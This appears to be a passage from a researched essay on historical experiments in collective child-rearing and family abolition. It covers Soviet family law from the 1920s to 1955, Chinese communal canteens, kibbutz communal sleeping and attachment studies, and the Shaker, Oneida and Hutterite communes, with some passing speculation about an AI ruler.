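The state had promised to bring up children just as war and famine were leaving huge numbers of them without parents. Alan Ball's *And Now My Soul Is Hardened* (1994) cites estimates of up to 7 million homeless children in 1922. State homes had room for roughly half a million. The first large trial of public child-rearing therefore took place during a disaster that family policy had not caused and that any government so poor would have struggled to handle.

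The government lifted the ban on adoption in April 1926 and began sending children to peasant households. According to *Recasting the vision*, about 190,000 children were living in state institutions the next year, and another 95,000 to 125,000 were on the streets. Officials planned to move 68,000 out of the homes by 1929. Peasants would take 22,000, factories and workshops 25,000, and the other 21,000 would return to their parents, who would receive financial help. Later the state offered city families 8 to 15 roubles a month for each child they took in. Some peasants kept the children out of school and worked them hard, as the drafters of the 1918 code had feared. When some of the children sued for wages, the courts had to reject their claims because the adoption decree gave them no right to be paid.

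The homes were often worse. Officials admitted that babies died in them at high rates, and by the early 1930s children in one Moscow home slept two or three to a bed. Of the 4,654 street children police rounded up in Moscow between January and July 1931, 55% had run away from children's homes. More than a third said they were on the streets because they had been unhappy in a home, while only slightly more than a quarter mentioned family trouble. Many children preferred the street to state care, though these figures leave out children who did well in the homes and so can't show how the average child fared.

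In the 1930s the government replaced help with punishment. It had forced peasants to merge their farms into collectives, and this and the famine that followed had orphaned many more children. In April 1935 a law sent children as young as 12 to the adult courts for theft and violence. Officials now denied that poverty caused juvenile crime and blamed parents, who could be fined 200 roubles for a child's hooliganism.

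### The laws of 1936 and 1944

Public services were growing when the state turned back to the family, and Kollontai's conditions briefly seemed to be in place. The state needed women in its new factories, so it increased creche places from about 257,000 in 1928 to over 5 million in 1934. Unemployment disappeared, and women made up 82% of new workers between 1932 and 1937.

But real wages fell by 49% between 1928 and 1932. A household that had lived on one wage now needed two, so a woman with a job still depended on her family. The state had taken over some of the childcare, but it relied on families to pool two low wages to support everyone in the home, a function that Kabo had identified and the planners had mostly ignored.

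The government published a draft of the 1936 law on 26 May and adopted the decree a month later. The draft set fees of 50 roubles for a first divorce, 150 for a second and 300 for a third. It fixed child support at a third of the father's pay for one child and up to 60% for three or more, with up to two years in prison for those who refused to pay. A mother who already had at least seven children would receive 2,000 roubles a year for five years for each further child.

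Jurists who had argued openly in the 1920s now mostly repeated approved phrases, but newspapers printed some frank letters from ordinary people. Many women welcomed the pressure on fathers. "Destroy all the men and everything will be in order," one worker shouted at a public meeting in Moscow. The ban on abortion was much less popular. Students wrote that they couldn't finish their courses with a baby, and others objected that they had no space at home. One young woman said it would be possible to think about larger families once the country had laundries, daycare and decent children's shoes. The government banned abortion anyway. NeMoskva's *June 27* (2026) gives the penalties as one to two years in prison for doctors and at least three for anyone who operated without medical training or in unsanitary conditions.

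The ban raised births only briefly. The birth rate rose from about 30 per 1,000 people in 1935 to nearly 40 in 1937, then fell to about 31 in 1940. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because couples had put off having children during the famine of 1932–33. Recorded abortions fell from 1.9 million in 1935 to 570,000 in 1937, then rose to 755,000 in 1939, according to Alexandre Avdeev, Alain Blum and Irina Troitskaya in *The History of Abortion Statistics in Russia and the USSR from 1900 to 1991* (1995). Most of the abortions recorded after the ban had been started illegally and were counted because the women then went to hospital. Women who had no complications, or who died at home, left no record, so the true number was higher.

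The 1944 edict went further, because the war had killed so many people. Nakachi's *N. S. Khrushchev and the 1944 Soviet Family Law* identifies the future Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev as its author and shows that the published versions hid his aim of raising the birth rate behind phrases about protecting mothers. The edict gave medals to mothers of large families and taxed people with few or no children. It also let men father children outside marriage without supporting them, which reversed one of the main achievements of 1918. Couples who wanted a divorce now had to go through two courts. Moscow had 10,000 to 12,000 divorces a year just before the war, but only 679 in 1945. Wartime separation accounts for part of the fall, but the city still had just under 4,000 divorces in both 1943 and 1944, so the new procedure probably had a large effect.

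Khrushchev's government legalised abortion again in 1955. In the repeal decree, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Repeal of the Ban on Abortions*, it acknowledged the great harm that operations outside hospitals had done to women's health, the same reason officials had given for legalising abortion in 1920. Nakachi (2008), in *Replacing the dead*, gives women much of the credit for the change, since many had continued to have abortions and had spoken up for legalisation.

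### Why did the state turn back?

The best-known early answer came from the émigré sociologist Nicholas Timasheff in *The Great Retreat* (1946). He argued that the Bolsheviks attacked the family because it passed on old beliefs, but returned to traditional institutions in the 1930s after finding that unstable families meant fewer births and less disciplined children. As evidence, he cited Moscow's hospitals, which recorded 57,000 births and 154,000 abortions in 1934. His account explains why official language changed so completely, but "retreat" is misleading because the old family differed in important ways from the one the state now promoted. Before the revolution, a husband could legally order his wife to live where he chose. The Soviet wife of 1936 had a job, her own pay and sometimes a creche place, though she also did most of the housework.

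Goldman divides the reversal into two stages. Until the early 1930s, officials brought back adoption and pursued fathers for money because the state could not afford to replace them, and most still expected the family to disappear eventually. The sociologist S. Ia. Vol'fson wrote in 1929 that the state had to use the family for the time being as "an auxiliary social formation". In 1935 and 1936 the leadership dropped that goal and turned to repression. The evidence that poverty caused the first stage is strong, since each retreat followed a particular shortage. Poverty explains the second stage less well, because creches were multiplying when the leaders dropped the goal, and a lack of money would not lead them to threaten doctors with prison.

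Other historians doubt that there was such a sharp break. Kaminsky, in *Utopian Visions of Family Life in the Stalin-Era Soviet Union* (2011), treats Stalin's family policy as a continuation of the radical tradition. The 1944 state allowance for unmarried mothers gives this view some support, since it was close to what Kollontai had promised in 1920. A harsher argument is that the state used families for its own ends throughout. It built creches when it wanted women in factories, and it banned abortion when, according to the encyclopedia article *Family Laws of 1936*, officials were worried about falling births, a shortage of labour and the possibility of war. Non-communist governments had similar worries. France restricted contraception and began giving medals to mothers of large families in 1920.

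Goldman's account seems right for the 1920s, and the harsher version of continuity fits the years after 1930 better. A richer government might have kept its creches open in 1922, and the women who lost their husbands' wages would have suffered much less. But more money would not have prevented the ban on abortion, because by then what the leaders wanted from families had changed. An AI ruler that sincerely maximised welfare would not share Stalin's aims, but it too might come to want more births, or more work, if its estimates changed. Soviet women had no means of holding the government to its earlier promises. The Party had closed its women's department in 1930, and the discussion of the 1936 law lasted a month and changed very little.

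### China's compulsory canteens

China replaced the family kitchen faster than the Soviet Union had, and with much more force. In 1958, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid growth, officials moved peasants into huge communes and set up canteens. By the end of the year about 90% of the rural population ate in one. In many villages officials took away families' grain and cooking pots. The food was free at first, and the economists Gene Hsin Chang and Guanzhong James Wen argue in *Communal Dining and the Chinese Famine of 1958–1961* (1997) that people ate through the reserves within months, so that hunger began before the harvest collapsed. The political scientist Dali Yang found that provinces where more people used the canteens had higher death rates, but zealous officials who pushed canteens may also have taken more grain for the state. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre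 Yared put more weight on the grain seizures in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015). They calculate that the 1959 harvest was large enough to prevent mass starvation, but that the government set its demands in advance and did not lower them where crops failed. Estimates of the deaths run from about 15 million to 45 million, and nobody can say how many people would have lived if they had kept their kitchens. The canteens probably made the famine deadlier even where they did not start it, because local officials could withhold meals as a punishment, and families had no stores of their own when a canteen ran out of food. The government made the canteens voluntary in 1961, and most of them soon closed.

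## What happened to children and parents in the kibbutz?

Soviet children's homes were too poor to be a good test of whether public child-rearing can work. The kibbutz is a better test. Its members wanted to raise children collectively, gave them the best of what they had, and kept the system going for about 70 years. Then one kibbutz after another voted to end communal sleeping, the most unusual part of the system.

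### A child's day and night

By the 1980s a kibbutz baby usually spent its first three months at home with its mother. When she went back to work part-time, the baby moved into an infants' house, where two caregivers looked after about six babies. The mother still came in to feed it, but she worked longer hours as the year went on. From the baby's second year a caregiver, or *metapelet*, was in charge for about nine hours a day, six days a week. Children were with their parents from about four in the afternoon until eight, when the parents took them back to the children's house and put them to bed.

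At night, two women watched over all the kibbutz's children under 12. They sat in one building, usually the infants' house, listened to the others over an intercom and made rounds. *Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1997) reports that about 50 women took turns, each serving for a week roughly every six months. They were all members of the kibbutz, so few were complete strangers to the older children. But a baby who woke up hungry might have to wait for one of the women to come, and often wouldn't know her.

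The early rules had been stricter. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) reports that before the 1940s, two or three caregivers with hospital training looked after 12 to 18 children, kept the infants' house almost sterile and limited parents' visits. Their main aim was to keep the babies alive, and they did this well. The rules relaxed later, but more slowly in some kibbutzim. At Kibbutz Hazorea, babies went straight from hospital to the infants' house until 1976. In *Bringing the Children Home*, Peled describes how her sister-in-law stood outside that house, heard her first son crying from hunger, and cried too because she couldn't go in until feeding time. Strict timetables were also used outside the kibbutz. Peled's own mother, who lived on the other side of the world, had fed a baby by the clock.

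### Why the founders chose it

The first reason for housing children apart from their parents was safety. The early settlers lived in tents in remote and often hostile places, and the founders of Hazorea suffered from typhoid and malaria. Children slept in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults rationed their own food.

The founders also wanted to change the kind of family they had grown up in. In the Jewish towns of Eastern Europe, women depended on men for money and parents had complete authority over their children. The founders believed that if the community took over childcare, women could work alongside men, and fathers could be affectionate instead of stern. They expected children who lived together from infancy to learn to share, and so grow up to be good kibbutz members.

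Later educators added a psychoanalytic theory that sleeping away from their parents would spare children the shock of seeing them have sex, as well as the jealous conflicts that Freud believed every child has with its parents. Aviezer and colleagues treat this mostly as a justification for a practice that already existed. They say that collective education began as a way to build a new society, and that children's needs became a central concern only later. They also cite a survey of 183 societies, none of which had infants sleep away from their parents. Many of those societies shared childcare among several adults during the day, so what was new about the kibbutz was separating children from their parents at night.

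### Forty-eight infants

In the late 1980s some kibbutzim had moved their children home to sleep and others had not, so researchers could compare them. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) studied 48 healthy infants aged 14 to 22 months, 25 of whom slept at home and 23 in infants' houses. Each infant came from a different infants' house, and both groups spent their days in the same kind of group care.

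The researchers used a standard separation test called the Strange Situation. The mother twice leaves the infant for three minutes, and a camera records what happens when she returns. A secure infant lets her comfort it. An avoidant infant does not try to approach her. An ambivalent infant wants contact but also resists it, and may still be upset three minutes after she returns. The people who rated the films did not know where each infant slept.

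| Result | Slept at home | Communal sleeping |
|---|---|---|
| Secure with mother, using the three ratings above | 20 of 25 (80%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Secure with mother, after adding a fourth rating, "disorganised" | 15 of 25 (60%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Mother's own rating matched her infant's (1997 study) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

"Disorganised" describes infants who show no consistent way of coping with the separation. Adding this rating lowered the share of secure infants in both groups but left the gap between them about the same. None of the 48 infants was avoidant.

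Nobody could assign families to kibbutzim at random, so Sagi and colleagues looked for other differences that might explain the result. They compared the mothers' ages, education, job satisfaction and anxiety about separation, and the infants' temperaments and illnesses. They filmed each mother as she tried to teach her child a task slightly too hard for it, and they observed the caregivers at work. The groups differed only in that mothers whose infants slept at home went away without them more often and for longer. This can't explain the gap, because infants who were separated more often were no more or less likely to be secure.

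The sample was small. Seven more secure infants in the communal group would have closed the gap, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 58 percentage points. The study is therefore decent evidence that communal sleeping made secure attachment less common, but poor evidence of how much. An earlier study makes a fluke less likely, though it found a gap only half as large. In 1985, Sagi and other colleagues found that 59% of 85 communally sleeping infants were secure with their mothers, compared with 75% of 36 infants in city day care.

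Selection bias is less of a concern here than in most childcare studies, because each kibbutz made one decision for all its families. Parents had not individually chosen to send a difficult baby away at night. But kibbutzim with communal sleeping tended to belong to the more socialist kibbutz movements, and Aviezer and colleagues note that adults in the home-sleeping kibbutzim were also more permissive with children. Some of the gap could come from such differences. However, every communal kibbutz in the 1994 study voted to bring its children home within two years of the observations, and many had delayed only because they couldn't yet afford larger homes. Their parents are therefore unlikely to have cared much less about having their children near them.

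It is harder to say how much an insecure rating matters. It isn't a diagnosis, and insecure Israeli infants tend to be ambivalent wherever they live, for reasons nobody has explained. A follow-up of the children from the 1985 study found that those who had been secure with their caregiver, the metapelet, were more empathic and independent in kindergarten, while attachment to the mother did not predict how children were doing at age five. Other evidence suggests that the bond with the mother had some lasting importance. *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood* (Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran, 2020) describes a study of communally sleeping children in early adolescence. Those who had been insecure with their mothers as infants were less emotionally mature and expressed a narrower range of emotions.

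### What was wrong with the nights?

Sagi and colleagues think inconsistent care made infants in the communal group ambivalent toward their mothers. These infants cried at night about ten times a week. A mother who came quickly during the day never came at night, and a different woman came in her place each week. Ambivalence is a reasonable response to a parent who is sometimes very attentive and sometimes can't be reached.

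To test part of this idea, the researchers in the 1997 study interviewed 45 of the mothers about their own childhoods and rated how openly and coherently they talked about them. In most populations, mothers who are secure by this measure tend to have secure infants, and the mother's and infant's ratings match in about three quarters of families. In the study, they matched about as often when infants slept at home, but in only 8 of 20 pairs when infants slept communally. Chance alone would have produced about 10 matches.

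The share of mothers who were secure was similar in the home-sleeping group (72%) and the communal group (65%). But 16 of the 18 secure mothers in the home-sleeping group had a secure infant, compared with 6 of the 13 in the communal group. A mother's own capacity for closeness seems to have helped her infant less when she had to leave at bedtime. Five of the seven insecure mothers in the communal group also had secure infants, which the theory does not predict, but with only seven mothers this could easily be luck.

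Fathers are a more serious problem for the theory. They were away at night too, but in the 1985 study 67% of communally sleeping infants were securely attached to their fathers, which is a normal rate. Aviezer and colleagues suggest that the kibbutz reduced the role of mothers but supported fathers, who spent more time with their infants than city fathers did. Another possible explanation is that infants expected comfort at night mainly from their mothers. Either explanation would mean the separation at night was only part of the cause.

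Children also slept worse in communal dormitories. Aviezer and colleagues report two studies that used motion sensors to record when children were awake. In one, children at home slept for longer stretches without waking than children in communal dormitories. In the other, the psychologist Epstein measured the same kibbutz children, aged one to six, before they moved home and again a year later. They slept poorly in the children's house. After the move they slept about as well as children who had always lived with their families, even though many of the homes were overcrowded because nobody had enlarged them yet. Some of the improvement may have come from the children being a year older.

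### Care by day

The same research found little harm in group care during the day. Infants who slept at home still spent more than 40 hours a week in the infants' house from the age of three or four months. Of these infants, 80% were securely attached, a rate at least as high as among infants in Israeli cities and higher than the 65% to 70% that most studies find elsewhere.

This comes close to a test of Aristotle's claim that people neglect what they share with many others. During the day, all the infants had a few adults who knew them well. At night, one group slept at home with their parents, while about 50 women took turns watching the other group, which was less secure. But those infants were both separated from their parents and looked after by changing carers, so the study can't show which mattered more. A kibbutz could have tested this by giving each infants' house the same nurse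 every night. If those infants had been as secure as the ones who slept at home, the changing carers would have been the cause, and a planner could fix that while still having infants sleep away from their parents.

The daytime care was unusually good. One review rated it the best in Israel, with a trained caregiver for every three or four children. Another study found that kibbutz toddlers learned more actively and played together more than toddlers in other day care. The main weakness was turnover. In a 1969 survey, between a quarter and a third of caregivers left each year. Parents lived nearby and could see how caregivers treated the children, which was not true of the Irish institutions where abuse became endemic. A ruler who copied the buildings and staffing ratios without letting parents in might get much worse results.

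### Into adulthood

In the 1950s the psychologist Albert Rabin found that kibbutz babies lagged behind others in social and verbal development, but that the lag had disappeared by the age of ten. *Family and Communally Raised (Kibbutz) Children 20 Years Later* followed up 146 of the people in his study when they were about 30. Those from the kibbutz had about as much education as the others and functioned about as well in their marriages. There was some evidence that they found it harder to form close friendships.

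*A century of childhood, parenting, and family life in the kibbutz* (2010), a review of research, memoirs and fiction, reports only negligible differences in the objective studies, but the interviews and therapists' case studies describe adults, especially women, with lasting scars, and mothers who regret how they behaved. Both could be accurate, because an average can hide serious harm to a minority. However, people who see a therapist are not a representative sample of those who slept in children's houses.

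Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran looked for such a minority. They gave questionnaires to 735 adults who had grown up with communal sleeping and 450 who had never lived on a kibbutz. On a five-point scale of comfort with closeness, the kibbutz group averaged 3.40 and the comparison group 3.53. On a scale of emotional intelligence, the averages were 3.75 and 3.83. Each gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the groups were equally anxious about relationships. But among the most anxious fifth of participants, the kibbutz group was clearly less comfortable with closeness. They conclude that communal upbringing left most people unharmed but had lasting effects on a vulnerable few.

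This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. A difficult childhood could make someone anxious, so sorting people by their present anxiety mixes up cause and effect. Many participants came from Facebook groups for people who had grown up on a kibbutz, and those with strong feelings about their childhood may have been more likely to respond. The comparison also covers kibbutz life as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of the nights.

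In *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence* (2019), Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues used government records, which don't depend on volunteers, to follow 36,369 people born between 1974 and 1993 who had lived on a kibbutz as children. Kibbutzim closed their children's houses in different years, so they could compare children born on the same kibbutz before and after the change. About two thirds of all the children later qualified for higher education, and being born into a children's house made almost no difference, on average, to whether they did.

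The average conceals a transfer from some children to others. If *F* and *M* are the father's and mother's years of schooling, the estimated effect of the children's house on a child's chance of qualifying, in percentage points, is

16.2 − 0.58*F* − 0.57*M*

A child gained nearly 5 points if both parents had 10 years of schooling, and lost about 2 points if both had 16. The effect was close to zero at 14 years each, which was about the average on a kibbutz.

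Children's houses therefore made chances somewhat more equal, as the founders had hoped. Each extra year of parents' schooling added about 1.5 points to the chance of qualifying for children who grew up entirely at home, and about 1 point for those who spent their whole childhood in a children's house. About two thirds of the advantage remained, even though every family in these communities already had the same income. Genes and the afternoons that parents still spent with their children probably account for some of it. On this measure, a ruler who maximised welfare would have had no reason to keep the houses, but one who cared most about the least advantaged children might have.

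Changes in wages may explain some of the effect. Around the time the children's houses were closing, many kibbutzim began to pay members different wages. This gave young people a new reason to study, which could have strengthened the influence of educated parents.

### Children who grew up like siblings

Kibbutz children raised in the same house rarely married each other, though nobody had planned this. In 1971 the sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 kibbutz marriages and found none between two people who had spent all of their first six years in the same group. Many scholars took this as support for the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck's argument that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other, whether or not they are related.

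The sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai questioned this in 2009, after interviewing 60 people who had grown up in children's houses. Many remembered being attracted to someone in their own group, and few had felt any aversion. Shor and Simchai thought that close-knit groups had discouraged romance between members. Each group also contained only a handful of possible partners, all about the same age, which must have contributed too. Defenders of Westermarck have replied that attraction may be weaker without disappearing. The pattern in the marriages is well established, but its cause is still disputed.

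### Why women did not become equal

Collective child-rearing freed mothers from much of the washing and feeding, but other women took over that work. Men never took on the professional care of young children. Peled notes that even the word *metapelet* (caregiver) is feminine, and that kibbutzim most respected farm work, which few women did. Childcare had low prestige, although everybody said it was important. The founders had moved childcare out of the home but left it to women, much as the Bolsheviks had planned to do with cooking.

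Many women were frustrated by the jobs open to them and put more of their energy into motherhood. They became the main supporters of bringing the children home, a change that gave them more housework and less time for meetings and committees. Lionel Tiger and Shepher argued in *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975) that this was largely because mothers have an inborn wish to be near their children. Some mothers clearly had a strong wish of this kind, but it can't explain why women also staffed the kitchens. No kibbutz ever tested what women would choose if half the caregivers were men.

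Fathers came closer to what the founders had wanted. They had free afternoons and spent them with their children. Even so, only seven of the 40 kibbutz fathers surveyed in *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* (2000) preferred communal sleeping, and all seven were over 50. Fathers whose children slept at home were more involved with them and more satisfied with being fathers.

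### How the kibbutzim changed their minds

Members voiced doubts about communal sleeping as early as the 1950s, and a few kibbutzim had never adopted it. The campaign to end it grew in the 1960s and 1970s, when kibbutzim became rich enough to build larger homes and younger members became less attached to socialist ideas. Psychologists also had some influence. Work by the British psychiatrist John Bowlby on children separated from their mothers had already persuaded kibbutz educators to involve parents more.

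The change spread as each kibbutz held its own vote. According to Ebenstein and colleagues, nearly 80% of kibbutz children born in 1975 started life sleeping communally, compared with about 25% of those born in 1985 and almost none by 1991. Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, and parents feared that one might hit a children's house. That year 14% of kibbutzim closed theirs. At Hazorea the children all moved home at once. One mother there told Peled that she felt bad for the people who had died, but that for her it was bliss.

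Peled interviewed ten mothers at Hazorea who had raised children both before and after the move. Those who had grown up in children's houses were less forgiving of the system than women who had joined as adults, though Peled had expected them to find it easier to accept. Some of the newcomers were glad to have an experienced metapelet because their own mothers lived far away, and they had accepted the rules when they applied for membership, a choice the women born there had never made. One woman remembered her own childhood in the children's house as a lot of fun, but said she was never at ease about leaving her children to sleep there. Another mother recalled her delight when her 14-month-old daughter broke a leg, because the night guard couldn't manage a baby in a cast and the child had to stay at home for three months.

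In *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002) argue that communal sleeping was bound to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. The unhappiness of mothers like these supports their argument, but "bound to" is too strong for a practice that lasted about 70 years. Its end also depended on money for bedrooms, fading ideology and, in some places, a war.

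The move to letting children sleep at home also depended on the vote. Soviet women could complain about the 1936 law but couldn't repeal it, whereas kibbutz mothers could raise the matter in the general assembly every year until they won. They could also point to a neighbouring kibbutz where children slept at home and the community had survived. The infants who cried at night had no vote, and even with their mothers' advantages the change took about 40 years from the first doubts, which is longer than a childhood.

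Baram, on the Lebanese border, was the last kibbutz to decide whether children should sleep at home. Young mothers there had pressed for a change for two years. According to South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*, one of them said of her child, "I want to be at his bedside when he cries at night." The members voted 134 to 27 to let the children sleep at home.

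## Did communes that abolished the family last longer?

The kibbutzim kept couples, but the Shakers and the Oneida community abolished them. The Shakers required celibacy, while Oneida practiced complex marriage, which made every adult a spouse of every other. Both groups outlived most American communes. Some sociologists concluded that giving up the family had helped them survive, but this is doubtful, partly because the Hutterites, who have lasted longer than either group, live as married couples with many children.

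### Celibacy among the Shakers

The Shakers lived in households of 50 to 100 people, which they called Families. Men and women shared a building but slept in separate rooms and used separate staircases. A husband and wife who joined lived as brother and sister, and elders watched for signs that any member was growing too fond of another. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022) reports that membership grew from 1,373 in 1800 to 3,842 in 1850, the most that any US census recorded.

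The Shakers never gave up celibacy, but they ran short of converts. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge counted 855 Shakers in the 1900 census, down from 3,842 in 1850. That is a loss of about 3% a year, so the Shakers of 1850 would have needed roughly 115 more lasting converts a year to keep their numbers steady. The economic historian John Murray, whose work Coşgel summarises, found that new members of one large Family at New Lebanon, New York, increasingly came from big cities and were less likely to stay than people from farms and small towns. That Family also grew whenever the American economy shrank, and men who joined during a downturn tended to leave.

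Children came to the Shakers with their parents, or as orphans and apprentices. Murray found that they were less likely to remain Shakers than people who joined as adults. This is unsurprising, since staying meant giving up marriage, which they had never chosen to do. Some had a parent outside who wanted them back. In 1814 James Chapman took his three children to the Shakers near Albany against the wishes of his wife, Eunice. She campaigned for years, and in 1818 the New York legislature passed a special act that ended the marriage and helped her recover the children.

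Adult Shakers seem to have lived well. Murray estimated that a Shaker aged 20 could expect to live at least ten years longer than others of that age. This was despite a high death rate from tuberculosis, which spread because Shakers lived close together and did not isolate the sick. Some of the advantage may have come from clean water, a good diet and, for women, never giving birth. But healthy people may also have been more likely to join a life of hard farm work and to stay in it. The evidence on the children's health is weaker. Shaker children were shorter than American children in later samples, but the country had grown richer by then, and many Shaker children had spent their first years in poor homes outside the community.

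### Complex marriage at Oneida

A man at Oneida who wanted to sleep with a woman usually had an older woman ask her, and she could refuse. To prevent pregnancy, men were supposed to avoid ejaculating, which kept births to about two a year among some 200 people. Members who effectively became a couple faced "mutual criticism", a meeting where others told them their faults. If that failed, leaders might send one of the pair to the community's branch in Connecticut.

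Noyes also taught that young people should have older, more spiritual partners. In practice, he and a few senior men were girls' first sexual partners, often when the girls were in their early teens. A girl could in theory refuse, but the man asking was the head of her religion, and she had grown up in a community that treated sex with older members as a duty.

In 1869 Noyes began a breeding programme, which he called stirpiculture. More than 50 young women signed a statement that they did not belong to themselves and would accept his decisions about who should have children. Couples applied to have a child together, and a committee approved or rejected them, mostly by judging their piety. The programme produced 58 living children in ten years, and Noyes fathered about ten of them. The children were healthy and few died young, but they also had good food, clean buildings and trained nurses,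 so their health is weak evidence that selecting the parents made a difference.

Noyes's son Pierrepont, one of these children, described the children's house fondly in *My Father's House* (1937). He remembered plenty of playmates and thought the system was harder on the mothers than on the children. His own mother could have him in her room only once or twice a week, and she tried to fit all her affection into the visit. When adults judged that a mother and child were too attached, they could suspend the visits. Around 1851, the girls had put their dolls into a stove because the adults thought dolls encouraged the same sort of attachment. Pierrepont's account is valuable, but he later ran the company that succeeded the commune and had reasons to remember it kindly.

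By 1879, clergymen outside Oneida were pressing for prosecutions, and members were quarrelling over who should sexually initiate the young and whether Noyes's son Theodore, an agnostic, could lead a religious community. That June Noyes fled to Canada, fearing arrest for sex with underage girls. Two months later the members gave up complex marriage on his advice, and many of them soon married. Some women with children by several men struggled to find a husband. The commune ended on 1 January 1881, when the members turned their common property into shares in a company.

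### Does a couple compete with the commune?

The best-known case for abolishing couples comes from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860, and counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successes. Almost all of those nine had practised celibacy or group marriage at some time, compared with fewer than a third of the other 21.

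Kanter argued that families compete with the commune for members' loyalty. Two people in love may be content with each other and lose interest in the group. Parents may want more for their child than the group is willing to give. If one member of a family becomes unhappy, several people may leave together. On her account, celibacy and complex marriage serve the same purpose because both stop members from forming exclusive couples.

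This was part of a broader theory she had set out in a 1968 article, *Commitment and Social Organization*. She argued that members stay in a commune if they have made sacrifices for it and invested in it. They feel close to each other if they have renounced competing relationships and share work and ritual. They obey its rules if they have gone through "mortification", such as confessing their faults in public, and have surrendered to its authority. Oneida did nearly all of this, so it's hard to know how much complex marriage contributed.

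Kanter's method also favoured her conclusion. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) recounts one of the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson's objections, that she counted a commune as celibate if it had ever been celibate. Zoar, a German settlement in Ohio, held its property in common for almost 80 years but was celibate for only about eight of them. Communes that lasted longer also had more time to try celibacy, so some link between celibacy and long life would appear even if celibacy did not help communes last.

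Another sociologist, John Hall, reanalyzed Kanter's data in 1988 and found that a shared ethnic background was strongly related to commitment. Several of her successful communes consisted of German-speaking immigrants. Members who left had to find work among strangers whose language they might barely speak, which would have kept people in the commune regardless of its rules about marriage.

Some evidence suggests that close ties within a commune help hold it together. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki studied American communes of the 1960s and 1970s and asked members whom they loved. The less love a person received from other members, the more likely that person was to leave. Zablocki counted affection of every kind, so this doesn't show that couples in particular make a commune stronger. But it does suggest that Kanter's account is incomplete, since a wife inside the commune can be a reason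 for her husband to stay.

### Counting active years

The anthropologist Christoph Brumann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *All the Flesh Kindred That Ever I See* (2003). He compared 43 fairly long-lived communes and argued that those which kept monogamous families had done best.

Much of Brumann's disagreement with Kanter is about how to measure how long a commune lasted. A celibate commune can linger for decades after it has stopped working as a community, because the last few members grow old together on land they already own. Brumann therefore counted a commune as active only until its membership fell below a set fraction of its peak.

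The American Shakers began to pool their property in 1787 and still existed in 2001, 214 years later. Brumann counts them as active for the first 113 years, until 1900, when they had 855 members, 22% as many as in 1850. The Harmony Society, a celibate German commune in Pennsylvania and Indiana, existed for 101 years but was active for only about 47. By the end it had a handful of members and a fortune from land, oil and railways.

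Oneida loses nothing under this rule, since it still had most of its members when it dissolved. Neither do the Hutterites, who now number about 50,000, more than ever before. They are a Protestant group that began in central Europe in the 1530s. They gave up communal living more than once, then resumed it in Russia in 1859 before moving to North America in the 1870s.

| Commune | Rule about couples | Years in existence | Active years | Share of its life spent active |
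|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakers, to 2001 | Celibacy | 214 | 113 | 53% |
| Harmony | Celibacy, from 1807 | 101 | about 47 | about 47% |
| Oneida | Complex marriage until 1879 | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Hutterites, 1859 to 2001 | Monogamous marriage | 142 | 142 | 100% |

Brumann's measure is better than a plain count of years, but its results depend on where he put the cut-off. If the cut-off were half of peak membership, the Shakers' active period would end by 1880, when the census counted about 1,850 of them. They would then have been active for roughly 93 years, which is still far longer than most communes of any kind have lasted. The Shakers therefore count against the view that a commune can't last without families.

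A more serious problem is that the measure counts members, and families add members by having children. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found in 1953 that the Hutterites had grown from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, over 4% a year, almost entirely through births. A Hutterite wife typically had about ten children. The Shakers shrank by 3% a year over much of the same period. Births would make the contrast large even if a married Hutterite were no more loyal to the colony than a celibate Shaker was to the Family. Kanter's theory is about loyalty, so Brumann's comparison can't refute it without separating the effect of loyalty from that of births.

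The share of children who stay is a better guide to loyalty, and the Hutterites did better than the Shakers on this too. Until at least the 1950s, very few people who grew up in a Hutterite colony left for good. Unlike young Shakers, they could marry and have children without leaving. Leaving also meant entering a world the colony had taught them to distrust, with little schooling and no property.

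The Hutterites kept the family but moved some of its functions to the colony. Each couple has its own apartment, but the colony owns all the property, everyone eats in a common dining hall, and children go to the colony's kindergarten from about the age of three. Because the colony supports everybody, a Hutterite family doesn't need to pool wages, as Kabo's Soviet families did, yet the family has survived. It is hardly a model of equality, though, since only baptised men vote on the colony's affairs.

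A commune's size may matter as much to its survival as marriage does. The website Peaceful Societies (2005) summarises an article in which the anthropologist Hanna Kienzler compared the Hutterites with Brumann's conditions for a long-lived commune. Brumann thought that communes of 75 to 500 people lasted best, especially if they could divide when they grew too large. A Hutterite colony buys a second farm once it has about 130 to 150 people, and half of them move there.

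Brumann also found that charismatic leaders had founded two thirds of the communes he studied, and that only a quarter of those communes survived for more than 15 years. It usually takes an exceptional leader to persuade married people to give up their marriages, so if communes without couples fail early, the cause could be their dependence on one person. Oneida fits this explanation, since nobody could replace Noyes. The Shakers, who outlived Ann Lee by building an orderly system of elders, may have escaped the problem. Kienzler objects that the Hutterites also had a charismatic founder, Jakob Hutter, so a commune with such a founder can evidently still last.

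### Costly demands

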